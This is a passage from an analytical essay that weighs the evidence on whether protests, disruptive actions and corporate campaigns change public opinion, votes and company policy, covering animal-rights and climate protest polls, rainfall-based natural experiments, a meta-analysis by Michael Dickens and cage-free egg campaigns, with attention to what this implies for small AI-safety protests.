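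The analysis doesn't remove the influence of other things that happened to the same people in the same weeks. *Used like Pawns or Treated like Kings?*, a commentary on the 2023 race, notes that UK television audiences for the Grand National often exceed 7.5 million. Viewers were especially likely to hear of the protest, and they also watched a broadcast that celebrates the sport. If the broadcast made them a little fonder of racing, the analysis would wrongly attribute that change to the protest.

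The order of events is also uncertain. Someone who had become irritated with animal activists for another reason might have followed the story more closely, in which case the change in attitude came first. The first poll had just asked respondents about Animal Rising, which may have made them more likely to notice it in the news.

Similar doubts apply to the results on media coverage. Compared with people who heard about the protest on the BBC, those who heard about it on ITV supported Animal Rising less, and those who heard about it from the Guardian, social media, friends or family supported it more. Rogers and colleagues adjusted for politics, demographics and attitudes towards animals, and concluded that the news outlet itself affected support. But people who heard about the protest from a friend probably have a friend who cares about animal rights, and none of those adjustments accounts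 for that.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the backlash. Social Change Lab measured outcomes that Animal Rising had said it wanted to influence, including agreement that society's relationship with animals is broken. Respondents who recognised this as the protesters' message could have rejected it to express annoyance with them, while caring about animals as much as before.

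Even so, the short-term backlash is fairly credible. Social Change Lab's randomized experiment with 4,757 people also found that most descriptions of disruptive protests worsened attitudes. The experiment's setting was artificial, and the poll's respondents chose their own exposure to the protest, but it would be a coincidence if these different weaknesses had produced errors in the same direction.

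### How a backlash can fade

Six months later, the researchers surveyed the panel again and received answers from 1,356 people. Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* reports that people who knew about the protest no longer differed much in their views on using animals for entertainment or food, or on whether society's relationship with animals is broken. The benefit had also faded, as people were thinking about animal welfare no more often than before the protest.

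The most encouraging explanation is that people remembered the protest but their irritation wore off. Ostarek and colleagues favour this explanation and describe the backlash as a short-term emotional reaction.

Forgetting could produce a similar result. Suppose 600 of the 1,356 people heard about the protest and their sympathy fell permanently by 0.3 points. Six months later, half of them tell the pollster they never heard of it. The researchers now count them as unaware, which lowers the comparison group's average. The measured gap shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.21 points, although nobody's sympathy has recovered. Researchers can avoid this by grouping people according to what they said just after the protest.

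The backlash may also have disappeared from the data because the sample changed. About a third of the original 1,997 people did not answer the last survey, and those annoyed by the protest may have been less willing to fill in another questionnaire about animals. The smaller sample also makes a remaining effect harder to detect, since the margin of error is about 13% wider with 1,356 people than with 1,720. The evidence is good enough to reject a large and lasting backlash, but a small one could have persisted.

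Over the same six months, the general public's attitudes towards animals improved. The researchers measured this with separate samples, totalling 1,441 people, and did not try to link it to the protest. *The impact of protest*, in The Ecologist, reported that Social Change Lab's director, Mabli Jones, nevertheless suggested such protests "may even pave the way" for a shift in attitudes. Ostarek and colleagues also speculate that the backlash might be a necessary setback on the way to progress. The Ecologist also reported that attitudes improved whether or not people knew of the protest, which suggests some other cause. The protest could have influenced people who never heard of it, for example by starting conversations, but these polls can't show that it did.

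How much a temporary backlash matters depends on when it happens. It might not harm a campaign if no legislature or company is about to make a decision, but it could defeat an AI bill if it comes in the two weeks before the vote.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25, the motorway around London. Social Change Lab used the campaign to look for a radical flank effect on Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity. The pollster YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*).

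Support for Friends of the Earth rose by two to three percentage points, according to the figure usually quoted from the original report. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) gives a rise from 50.4% to 53.7%, or 3.3 points, citing the researchers' 2024 article in *Nature Sustainability*. The fund, which gives money to climate protest groups, converts this into 2.02 million new supporters. That would require 61 million adults, but the UK has about 54 million, so 1.8 million is closer.

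The gap between the two versions is small and could come from a different choice of respondents. An analyst can calculate the starting figure from all 1,741 people or only from the 1,415 who answered twice. Suppose 52.8% of those who stayed supported Friends of the Earth at the start, but only 40% of the 326 who dropped out. The starting figure for everyone would then be 50.4%, and a rise to 53.7% would include 2.4 points from losing less supportive people and less than one point of real change. Comparing the same 1,415 people at both times avoids this problem.

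Surveying the same people twice also reduces the margin of error. With two separate samples of 1,415, the margin on the change would be about 3.7 points either way, so a rise of 3.3 points could easily be due to chance. People tend to give similar answers each time, so much of the chance variation cancels out in a panel. If the correlation between a person's two answers is 0.7, the margin falls to about two points.

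The journal article's main claim is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth and to support it more. Like the Grand National study, it relates changes in awareness to changes in attitude, so it doesn't depend on either version of the rise. This link is better evidence than the national figures, because the COP27 climate summit opened on 6 November and could have raised support for environmental charities among everyone. It's still not proof, since people who follow climate news closely were more likely to hear about both the blockade and the summit.

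The questionnaire may have helped to produce the contrast. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* shows that before rating the two groups, one after the other, respondents read that Just Stop Oil organises protests such as blocking roads, and that Friends of the Earth uses petitions, legal challenges and community organising. If both surveys used these descriptions, the wording alone can't explain a rise from the first to the second. But the result applies to people who had just read how the groups differ, as in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, and someone stuck behind a roadblock may not think of Friends of the Earth.

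In an article for Big Issue, Social Change Lab's director wrote that awareness of the protest "made people more likely to support" Friends of the Earth, and to volunteer, donate or contact their MP. The study supports only the weaker claim that awareness and these outcomes changed together. For volunteering, donating and contacting an MP, the survey could measure only what people thought they would do. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, a separate study, combined media analysis with opinion surveys and concluded that Just Stop Oil got considerable media attention but had limited success beyond that.

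### Peacock's criticism and Ozden's reply

Earlier in 2022, Social Change Lab had commissioned three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, before, during and after another Just Stop Oil campaign, and found no sign that the protests had reduced support for climate policies. In an online discussion, Jacob Peacock, who worked with Mathur on the 2021 review of animal welfare appeals, criticised both this poll and Social Change Lab's review of the literature on protest. James Ozden, who then led Social Change Lab, replied there.

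Peacock argued that the poll was very vulnerable to social desirability bias, and that surveying people before the protests didn't solve the problem. A large protest signals that part of society wants action on climate change, so people who have seen it may feel more pressure to say they agree. This added pressure would affect only the later surveys. It could even hide a backlash, if people privately became less supportive of climate policy but felt less able to admit it.

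Ozden replied that any bias should be about the same in all three surveys and so would not affect the change between them. Only 18% of respondents supported the protests, which suggested to him that people felt little pressure to please the protesters. If anything, he expected people to feel pressure to oppose them. He added that Social Change Lab had already treated the poll as its weakest form of evidence.

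Peacock pointed out that someone can dislike the protesters and still feel that climate action is the respectable thing to support. Neither Peacock nor Ozden could say which way the bias ran, and Peacock thought that for this reason alone little could be learned from the survey. Peacock's argument is stronger, because Ozden's defence works only if the bias stayed constant, and the poll can't show whether it did. The samples were also too small for a finding of no change to be very reassuring. Two polls of 2,000 people each have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 4.4 points, so they could easily have missed a two-point fall.

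The two also disagreed about the literature review, which rated its confidence in a claim by the number of sound studies that supported it. Peacock said that by this standard, 1,000 studies of a useless intervention would provide strong evidence that it worked, since about 50 would reach significance by chance. Ozden answered that the team had looked for studies on both sides and should have described the share that supported each claim. Of five studies on voting, four had found clear positive effects and the fifth had found them in some contexts. He calculated the probability of five false positives as 0.05 to the fifth power, or about one in three million.

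That calculation works only if nobody ran other studies and left them unpublished. Ozden acknowledged some publication bias but thought it unlikely to be extreme enough to produce five false positives. That is reasonable, because it would take about 100 studies, and few researchers study protests.

Peacock also worried that a review of "unusually influential" movements had chosen its cases because they succeeded. Ozden said the team had not excluded any study for finding a weak effect, and that academics tend to study large movements. Peacock accepted this and thought the review might be more informative than it had first seemed. But the typical protest is small, and the review contains almost no evidence on small protests.

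### When few people hear about a protest

Small protests are also the hardest to study with polls. The formula for the size of a randomised trial also works for two separate polls. If support starts near 50%, and the pollster again wants an 80% chance of detecting a change, it becomes:

n per poll = 3.92 ÷ (change in support)²

The Grand National polls averaged about 1,850 people. Two separate polls of that size can detect a change of about 4.6 percentage points (3.92 ÷ 0.046² ≈ 1,850).

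A protest has less effect on national opinion when few people hear about it. Suppose 5% of the public hear about an AI protest, and support for a pause rises by five points among them. National support then rises by 5% of five points, or 0.25 points. A pollster would have to question about 630,000 people before the protest and another 630,000 after it to detect a change that small.

| Share of the public who hear of the protest | National change if their support moves five points | People needed per poll |
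|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 points | 630,000 |
| 20% | 1 point | 39,000 |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 6,300 |
| 92% | 4.6 points | 1,850 |

An ordinary poll could therefore detect a five-point shift only if nearly everyone had heard of the protest. After a march by 300 people, a pollster should expect to see no detectable change, whether the march worked well, failed or backfired.

A panel, which questions the same people before and after a protest, needs a smaller sample. Suppose the correlation between people's two answers is 0.8, and the pollster compares the change among the 5% who heard about the protest with the change among everyone else. A panel of about 6,600 people, 330 of whom heard about the protest, would be enough to detect a five-point difference. But most of the reduction in sample size comes from comparing people who heard about the protest with people who didn't, and that comparison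 has all the difficulties of the Grand National study.

Some protests reach almost everyone. According to Climate Emergency Fund, YouGov found that the share of British people who named the environment as one of the country's top three issues rose from 17% to 29% around the time of Extinction Rebellion's protests in April 2019. That rise is too large to be due to chance, but Greta Thunberg spoke in Parliament and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change the same month. The poll can't show how much the protests, the speech and the documentary each contributed.

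Researchers can also combine data from many protests. Climate Emergency Fund describes a 2024 study by Brehm and Gruhl, which found that Germans were 1.2% more likely to report concern about climate change in the 14 days after a climate protest, while a major heatwave or dry spell raised the likelihood by 0.5% to 0.8%. If 1.2% means percentage points and about half of people were concerned beforehand, detecting a change that small around one protest would require two polls of about 27,000 people each. Combining protests also makes it less likely that one unrelated event explains the result. AI campaigners have held far fewer protests than the German climate movement, so they would need years of surveys to do the same.

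### Polls around AI protests and attacks

No pollster appears to have asked the public about an AI protest or hunger strike in 2025 or 2026, or to have measured how attacks linked to opposition to AI affected support for regulation.

Researchers could have polled the public before and after several recent protests. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes hunger strikes in the Bay Area, the UK and India in 2025. Michael Trazzi held a week-long one outside Google DeepMind's London offices, having found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy to ignore. The article also covers a lockdown of OpenAI's San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by someone linked to Stop AI. PauseAI marched in London in February 2026.

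Polls on other subjects suggest that few people would have heard about these events. The London march took place in a week when a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon dominated AI headlines, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* Yet in a poll of 1,976 US adults for ITIF on 25 February, 56% had heard little or nothing about that dispute. A march of 300 people in another country would have reached far fewer US adults. Even in Britain, 5% may be too high an estimate of the share of people who heard about the march.

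Many more people heard about the attacks of April 2026. On 6 April, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026). Four days later, someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, reports that the suspect was allegedly carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives' names and addresses, and had warned online that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

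Two pollsters happened to measure opinion shortly before the attacks. Quinnipiac University (2026) published a national poll on AI on 30 March. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adults between 31 March and 2 April, and found that 54% felt cautious about advances in AI and 47% felt concerned. If YouGov had repeated its questions in the week after the attacks, it could have detected a change of about six points. But it could not have separated the effect of the attack about data centres from the effect of the attack about extinction.

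Later polls were taken too long after the attacks or asked about something else. YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* reports that in a June poll, most Americans said AI development was moving too fast, and pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one. By then, two months of other AI news could also have shifted opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to the centres grew during 2026. That makes a large and lasting backlash against their opponents unlikely, but opposition might have grown even faster without the shooting. Dawn also reports that commentators on TikTok and similar platforms played down or justified the attacks, but those posts don't show how many other people the attacks put off.

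Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports the poll closest in time to the attack on Altman's home. It surveyed 2,000 US adults from 21 to 23 April, 11 to 13 days after the attack, and found that 31% were not familiar with Altman, 28% had an unfavourable opinion of him and 18% a favourable one. Some of the 31% may have heard about an attack on a technology executive's home but forgotten his name. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, nobody can tell whether the attack won Altman sympathy.

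For AI campaigners, it matters more whether the attack damaged groups that had nothing to do with it. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can leave a whole movement feeling "tarnished". The public had some grounds for linking the attack to AI campaigners. PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the group but had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). None of the messages explicitly called for violence.

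Suppose 40% of Americans heard about the attack and support for a pause fell by five points among them. National support would have fallen by two points, and detecting that would have taken two polls of 9,800 people each. A panel survey could have detected the change with far fewer people, but only if they had answered the same questions before 10 April. Campaigners can survey a panel before a march they have planned, but they can measure the effect of an unexpected attack this way only if the survey is already running.

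## Protests and the weather: natural experiments

Polls taken before and after a protest also pick up the effects of everything else that happened in between. Comparing different places over the same period removes much of this problem, because national news reaches every town at about the same time. But towns with large protests differ from towns with small ones in other ways, so researchers need a chance event that makes protests larger in some places than in others, and they have mostly used rain.

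### Why protests and votes rise together

If candidates who favour AI regulation win 55% of the vote in towns that had marches for it and 45% in other towns, the marches may have won votes. The towns with marches might also have voted the same way without them, because people organise marches where they have plenty of supporters.

A researcher can adjust only for differences that somebody has measured, such as earlier votes, income and education. If layoffs at a local employer made people in some towns newly worried about AI, that worry could have caused both the march and the votes, and even after adjusting, the researcher would attribute the whole difference in votes to the march.

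### How the rainfall method works

Fewer people join an outdoor protest when it rains, and the rain doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a date on which groups had planned protests in many places.
2. Find out where it rained that day, and how likely rain was in each place at that time of year. Seattle is wetter than Phoenix and also votes differently, so researchers compare places that had the same chance of rain.
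3. Check that attendance was lower where it rained.
4. Compare later votes or opinions in the wet and dry places.

The wet places stand in for a control group, although many of them still had a protest, just a smaller one. Researchers often go on to estimate the effect of each additional protester:

votes per protester = (difference in votes between dry and wet places) ÷ (difference in attendance)

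This division requires a stricter assumption than the comparison does, that rain affects votes only by changing the number of protesters. Economists call rain an instrumental variable here, and the assumption the exclusion restriction. If rain also spoils the mood of the people who turn up, the formula wrongly attributes the effect of their bad mood to the drop in the number of protesters.

### The Tea Party rallies

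*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for federal tax returns, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties. At least a tenth of an inch of rain fell that day in 588 of the 2,758 counties studied. On average, 0.16% of a county's population attended a rally, and rain lowered that share by 0.082 percentage points, about half.

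In the House of Representatives election 18 months later, the Republican vote in the wet counties was lower by 1.04% of the population, about 7% of the average Republican vote. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives between 12 and 13 additional Republican votes per protester, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 21. Democratic votes hardly changed, which suggests that the rallies did more to bring new voters to the polls than to convert Democrats.

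The study also measured politicians' decisions, which none of the polls or survey experiments on protests did. In 2010, representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative group tracked, and Democratic incumbents in those districts were nine percentage points more likely to retire.

Madestam and colleagues ran two kinds of placebo test. They first checked the 2008 election, which rain in April 2009 cannot have affected, and found no significant difference between wet and dry counties. They then repeated the analysis with the rain on 627 April days between 1980 and 2008. For the Republican vote share, 9.1% of those days gave an estimate larger in absolute size than the real one. The ordinary calculation gives the chance of such a result as only about 2.5%, which overstates the strength of the evidence. The evidence is stronger when the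 study combines all its outcomes, because only 2.9% of the placebo days then gave a larger effect.

Twelve votes per protester is a surprisingly large effect. The estimate may be high partly because the method measures the influence of protesters who stay at home when it rains. If these people are more moderate than the rest and have more influence on their neighbours, the average protester wins fewer than twelve votes. Madestam and colleagues think the effect came largely from people who met at the rallies and then organised locally. Counties with dry rallies in 2009 had about 13% more local organisers in 2010, and a dry rally roughly doubled attendance at the next year's rally.

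### The Women's March and Earth Day

Three million people joined the Women's March on 21 January 2017, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Larreboure and González (2021), in *The Impact of the Women’s March on the U.S. House Election*, tried to copy the Tea Party study but found that rain did not predict attendance, so they used an algorithm to select the best predictor from 50 weather measures. It selected temperature. Attendance was lower where the day was unusually warm, perhaps because people found other things to do outdoors.

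If 50 useless measures were tested, the best would usually look significant by chance. This link was strong enough that chance would produce it in fewer than one in 100 such searches, provided the analysis correctly allowed for neighbouring counties having similar weather. The algorithm also chose the measure that best predicted attendance, not votes, so it could not pick the one with the most impressive political result.

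Where an additional 1% of the population joined the 2017 Women's March, women's share of the vote in the 2018 House election was about 10 points higher, and turnout was 1.5 points higher. Women in both parties gained by similar amounts. But a county's vote share for women depends heavily on whether a woman is on the ballot, so the march may have worked by encouraging women to run as well as by persuading voters. Moresi's *The Impact of the 2017 Women's March on Female Political Representation* compared places nearer to and further from the protests. It found instead that the protests led more conservative women to enter Republican primaries but did not help them win, and that Democratic women made gains regardless of how close they were to a protest.

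The first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, allows a much longer follow-up. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) compared counties where it rained that day with counties where it didn't. Michael Dickens describes their results in *Do Protests Work?*. In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people in places that were drier that day were 0.9 points more likely to say that the country spent too little on the environment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among people who had been under 20 on Earth Day, the difference was 1.7 points and statistically significant. Rain that day also predicted more birth defects in the 1980s, which Hungerman and Moorthy attribute to weaker local action against pollution.

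The birth defects result easily passes the usual statistical tests, and rain on other days did not predict birth defects. But the evidence for the steps between the demonstrations and birth defects is weak. Of the five pollutants the study measured, only carbon monoxide changed significantly, and two moved slightly in the wrong direction. If the demonstrations prevented birth defects by reducing pollution, one would expect clearer effects on pollution than on birth defects, unless the study failed to measure the pollutants that mattered.

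### The riots of 1968

Omar Wasow used rain to study the violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. in April 1968. According to Dickens's review, the Democratic share of the white vote was 5.56 points lower where there was more violence. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 10.4 points, so the violence probably backfired electorally, but the size of the effect is uncertain. PoliSciData gives Wasow's own range as 1.5% to 7.9%.

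Wasow also found that Democrats gained votes near nonviolent protests. This finding comes from comparing similar counties with and without protests, not from a natural experiment, so people may have protested where opinion was already moving their way.

The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the 1968 result to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. Larreboure and González cite Enos and others' study of the 1992 Los Angeles riot as evidence that violence can help protesters achieve their goals. This finding differs from the 1968 result, but both could be correct because winning a policy and winning an election are different outcomes.

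### Black Lives Matter and the failed placebo tests

In the summer of 2020, millions of Americans protested after a police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May. Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Weather to protest*, used rain to estimate the protests' effect on that year's presidential election, and found that they raised the Democratic share of the vote by 2.7 points.

They also ran the analysis for nine placebo periods, in which the protests could not have been the cause. If the method were sound, about one placebo period in 20 would give a significant result, but six of the nine did. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, a month before the protests began, had nearly the same apparent effect as rain during the protests.

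Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that places with a wet April also tended to have a wet June. That could explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. If the correlation between April rain and June rain were 0.3, for example, the April "effect" should be about 30% as large as the real June effect. The two would be nearly equal only if the correlation were close to perfect.

The result also depends heavily on how the analysis treats neighbouring counties. In the main model, an additional 1% of a county's population protesting raised the Democratic share by 3.3 points. In a version that ignored neighbouring counties, the increase was 11.9 points. Dickens points out that the lower figure leaves out any effect a protest has on voters in the next county, which campaigners would want to count. However, the higher figure may include differences between regions that had nothing to do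 with protests.

The published article adds a second method, which compares how votes changed in counties with and without protests. Counties with protests moved 1.2 to 1.8 points further towards the Democrats, according to King's College London's *Black Lives Matter movement had a significant and decisive impact*. This method doesn't depend on the weather, but it assumes that the two groups of counties would otherwise have changed in the same way. The researchers also tracked opinion week by week using daily survey answers from 85,106 adults, according to PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short-term conservative backlash*. The protests seem to have caused a conservative backlash at first and a shift to the left later. The backlash against the Grand National protest had also faded six months later.

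### What else the weather changes

The most general criticism of these studies is that weather affects almost everything. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 possible violations of the exclusion restriction, each a variable that earlier research had linked to the weather. An earlier version listed 137 (*Piranhas in the rain*, blog post, 2020).

Researchers have used rain to explain who attends Independence Day celebrations, who votes and how severe riots become. Each study is valid only if rain affects its outcome through a single route. If rain changes all of these things and several of them affect elections, researchers cannot safely assume that rain affects elections only through protests. Mellon considers this strong initial evidence against every study that uses weather in this way.

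There is good reason to distrust studies that use rain to measure the effects of protests by default, but some of them can be defended. A wet afternoon may put people off voting that evening, but it is unlikely to change how they vote 18 months later unless something important happened that afternoon. Placebo dates test this directly. If ordinary rain had lasting political effects, the 627 April days in the Tea Party study would have produced many estimates as large as the real one, and they did not. The Black Lives Matter study fails the same test.

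Tests using placebo dates can't detect a way for rain to affect votes that exists only on the day of a protest. Local newspapers in wet areas published about one fewer article on the Tea Party in the week of the rallies, a fall of 20% to 25%. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may have reduced coverage directly, as well as by shrinking the crowds. This undermines the estimate of 12 votes per protester, which assumes that rain affected votes only through crowd size. The finding that dry rallies won votes isn't undermined, because coverage of a protest is an effect of the protest.

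Larreboure and González calculated how large a direct effect of temperature would have to be to make their results indistinguishable from zero. It would have to account for almost half of the measured effect for two of their three main outcomes, but only 18% for the third, which is not a wide margin.

A separate problem is that rain falls on whole regions at once. A commenter on the blog post *When do protests affect policy?* (2017) called rain a pretty good instrument but conceded that large weather systems could cause trouble. If one storm covers the Northeast while voters there are moving away from the Republicans for unrelated reasons, rain will appear to reduce the Republican vote.

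Treating every county as a separate experiment makes this worse. If each storm covers a block of 50 counties, and unexplained changes in the vote have a correlation of 0.2 within a block, the usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 2,758 counties then contain only as much information as about 255 independent ones, and the true margin of error is 3.3 times the uncorrected one. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) showed with simulations that standard tests can find an effect of rain in up to 99% of cases where none exists. The better protest studies correct for shared weather and use placebo dates to check whether the correction worked, which it mostly did in the Tea Party study.

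### Dickens's review

Dickens donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and published *Do Protests Work?* in 2025. Dickens declared a conflict of interest, writing, "I would prefer to find that protests work." The review is still strict about which evidence it counts. It leaves out two studies that only correlate protests with votes, one on the Ku Klux Klan and one on European elections, along with Wasow's results on nonviolent protest. It also excludes the Black Lives Matter study from the main analysis because it failed placebo tests, although including it would have raised the average slightly.

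That left three studies of nonviolent protest. To test for publication bias, Dickens invented a matching study for each real one, with the same margin of error and an effect of zero, and pooled them all again.

| Outcome | Studies | Average difference | p-value | Average with invented null studies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Tea Party, Women's March, Earth Day | 1.59 points | 0.001 | 0.80 points | 0.049 |
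| Vote share, rain only | Tea Party, Earth Day | 1.14 points | 0.007 | 0.58 points | 0.104 |
| Public support | Tea Party, Earth Day | 2.68 points | 0.249 | 0.74 points | 0.256 |

The 1.59-point figure is an average of quite different measures: the Republican share of the vote, women's share of the vote, and the share of people who wanted more spending on the environment. Dickens uses the last, an opinion, as a stand-in for votes because the Earth Day study didn't measure votes.

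The Women's March figure also appears to contain an error. Temperature is a continuous variable, so Dickens had to convert its effect to compare it with the difference between wet and dry places. The convention Dickens cites uses the effect of a two-standard-deviation change. Larreboure and González report about 4 points for one standard deviation, so the converted figure would be about 8. Dickens entered 2.48, apparently by halving the reported figure instead of doubling it. With 8 points instead, the same formula gives an average of about 2.5 points, but the 95% interval widens from 0.7–2.5 to roughly 0.2–4.9 because the three studies' estimates are no longer close together.

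Dickens concludes with 90% confidence that protests work in certain contexts. Readers can use the review's likelihood ratios to check how much of that confidence the pooled studies justify. A likelihood ratio of 7 means that the data are seven times as probable if the true effect equals the estimate as if it is zero. Someone who starts at 50% should then move to 7 ÷ (7 + 1), or about 88%.

The likelihood ratio for vote share is 257, which would justify more than 99% confidence. It falls to 7 with the invented null studies and to 3.8 in the version limited to rain, which supports 79% confidence. All these figures are upper limits, because they compare zero effect with the effect size that fits the data best and assume that the weather method is sound.

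So three studies alone don't justify 90% confidence unless one assumes little publication bias and trusts the method. Dickens says much the same in the discussion below the review, putting confidence in the meta-analysis at perhaps 75% and attributing the rest to weaker evidence. The conclusion is also modest. It requires only that some protests have worked somewhere, and the Tea Party study alone is fairly good evidence of that. It doesn't imply a 90% chance that the next protest will help.

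Dickens kept violent protests separate. Adding the 1968 riots lowers the average effect on vote share from 1.59 to 1.06 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The separation is reasonable, because laboratory experiments also find that violent protest does worse than nonviolent protest, but Dickens did not preregister it.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US wrote in the same discussion that the review would not have changed much for her organisation, whatever it found. Elmore thinks a few historical cases can't control for enough variables, and that measuring votes misses other benefits, such as showing commitment and building a movement. The second point is partly testable, because the Tea Party study used the same method to measure organisers, donations and later attendance, all of which rose after dry rallies.

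### Large American protests and small AI ones

The five natural experiments cover an unusual set of protests, all of them large, nationwide and American. The method works only when protests happen in many places on the same day and draw enough people for rain to make a difference. Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *Protests*, found a similar bias in protest research generally. They compared published studies with a database of 1.2 million protest events and concluded that scholars study the United States too often and neglect the small, less successful protests that make up the majority.

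Protests about animals and AI are much smaller.

| Protest | People |
|---|---|
| Women's March, January 2017 | 3 million |
| Tea Party rallies, April 2009, in total | 440,000–810,000 |
| Tea Party rallies, average per county with a rally | 815 |
| PauseAI rally, 2026 | about 1,000 |
| PauseAI march in London, February 2026 | 300 |
| Median animal protest in the US | 7 |
| First PauseAI UK protest, 2023 | 2 |

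The largest documented AI protest of 2026 was therefore about the size of one ordinary Tea Party rally, and more than 500 of those rallies took place on a single day. Dickens expects small protests to work if large ones do, but admits there is very little evidence for this. If protests work mainly because people meet there and go on to organise, a gathering of 20 could have an effect proportionate to its size. But if they work by attracting newspaper coverage or making politicians worry about votes, a small protest may achieve nothing.

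Dickens also notes that a cause that can draw crowds across the country can't be far outside mainstream opinion, and that more radical demands might be more likely to backfire. AI campaigners may be in a better position than animal advocates here, because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast and many might sympathise with a march for stricter rules or a slower pace. Fewer would sympathise with a march for a permanent ban on general-purpose AI, which is further from existing policy than any demand in the five studies.

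The Tea Party and the Black Lives Matter protesters could also benefit from a party that voters already associated with their cause. Additional Republican votes helped the Tea Party directly. Someone persuaded by an AI safety march has no obvious party to vote for, so even a successful march might have no visible effect on election results.

AI safety campaigners could in principle use the rainfall method, since protesters in several US cities called for a freeze on AI in October 2026. A day of protests that drew 5,000 people would be just over 1% of the size of the lowest estimate for the Tea Party. If rain again halved attendance and each protester won as many votes as a Tea Party protester did, the vote in wet counties would be lower by about 0.012% of the population. The standard error in the Tea Party study was 0.30%, 25 times as large. The number of local volunteers and attendance at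 the next protest would be better outcomes to measure, because they start close to zero and one rained-off event could plausibly halve them.

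## Corporate campaigns: from pledges to changed practice

Companies can be easier to study than voters, because a company that gives in to a campaign usually announces it. Since 2005, animal advocates have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More than 2,700 companies had pledged to do so by June 2025, according to *Crunch time for cage-free* (Bollard and Buckland, 2025). Researchers can count the pledges, check whether companies kept them and track how many hens still live in cages.

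### How a cage-free campaign works

Most laying hens live in battery cages, which give each bird less than half a square foot. In cage-free housing they can walk around a barn, perch and lay their eggs in nests. Some farms compromise with enriched cages, which have more space and a perch and which the European Union still allows.

Advocates pressure supermarkets, restaurants and food manufacturers rather than egg farmers. Few shoppers could name an egg farm, but a supermarket has a reputation to protect and can influence its suppliers.

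Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded many of the campaigns, describes the method in *Why Are the US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* The method starts with a specific request that companies stop buying eggs from caged hens by a set date. Most of the large US groups agreed to concentrate on this issue, whereas companies had previously faced several demands at once. Advocates then ask for a private meeting, where they outline the campaign they will launch if the company refuses. Many companies pledged after seeing the plan. If a company refuses, advocates escalate with petitions, street protests, online videos, adverts near its headquarters and shareholder resolutions. They also work on one industry at a time, so that each pledge puts pressure on the company's competitors.

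*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) describes how a coalition of groups launched a public campaign against Costco in 2015 after private talks failed. Costco made a cage-free pledge that December, and by September 2018, 89% of the shell eggs it sold in the US were cage-free.

After a company pledges to use only cage-free eggs, advocates monitor it by reading its public reports, asking its suppliers or relying on outside audits, as Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* explains. They count the pledge as fulfilled once the company announces that all its eggs are cage-free.

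Monitoring can lead to a second campaign. Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2025, but in late 2024 it moved the deadline to 2032. Advocates protested at its headquarters near Amsterdam and ran Super Bowl adverts in New England, according to Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026). In March 2026 the company kept the 2032 deadline but agreed to targets every two years and annual progress reports, which will make it easier to see whether it is falling behind again.

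### Whether advocates caused the pledges

Open Philanthropy was confident early on that companies would not have made these pledges without the advocates, though it did not set out its evidence. It had given $3 million to the four main US groups, so it was judging its own grantees. It was less sure that its grants had made a difference, and wrote that much or all of the success may have been inevitable after the first pledges, which came before those grants. Both judgements could be right, because advocates could have caused every pledge even if the extra $3 million changed nothing. A donor needs to know what the extra money changed.

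In 2018, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, looked for evidence that campaigns caused companies to make pledges. Faunalytics reports that Founders Pledge found three signs that they did: many large companies pledged right after campaigns against them, some announced their pledges jointly with advocacy groups, and few pledges came in periods without campaigns.

The timing is suggestive, but other things changed too. The surge of US pledges began in 2015. On 1 January that year, a California law began to require that all eggs sold in the state come from hens with more space. An outbreak of avian influenza had begun in December 2014, and over the next six months the country lost 12% of its laying hens. The price of conventional eggs rose closer to that of cage-free eggs, which made cage-free eggs more attractive.

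Faunalytics wants a shared database of which companies advocates approached, when, and with what tactics. Researchers could then compare these companies with similar ones that nobody had approached. The comparison could overstate the campaigns' effect if advocates chose companies that were likely to give in, or understate it if other companies pledged because they feared being targeted next.

### From pledges to hens

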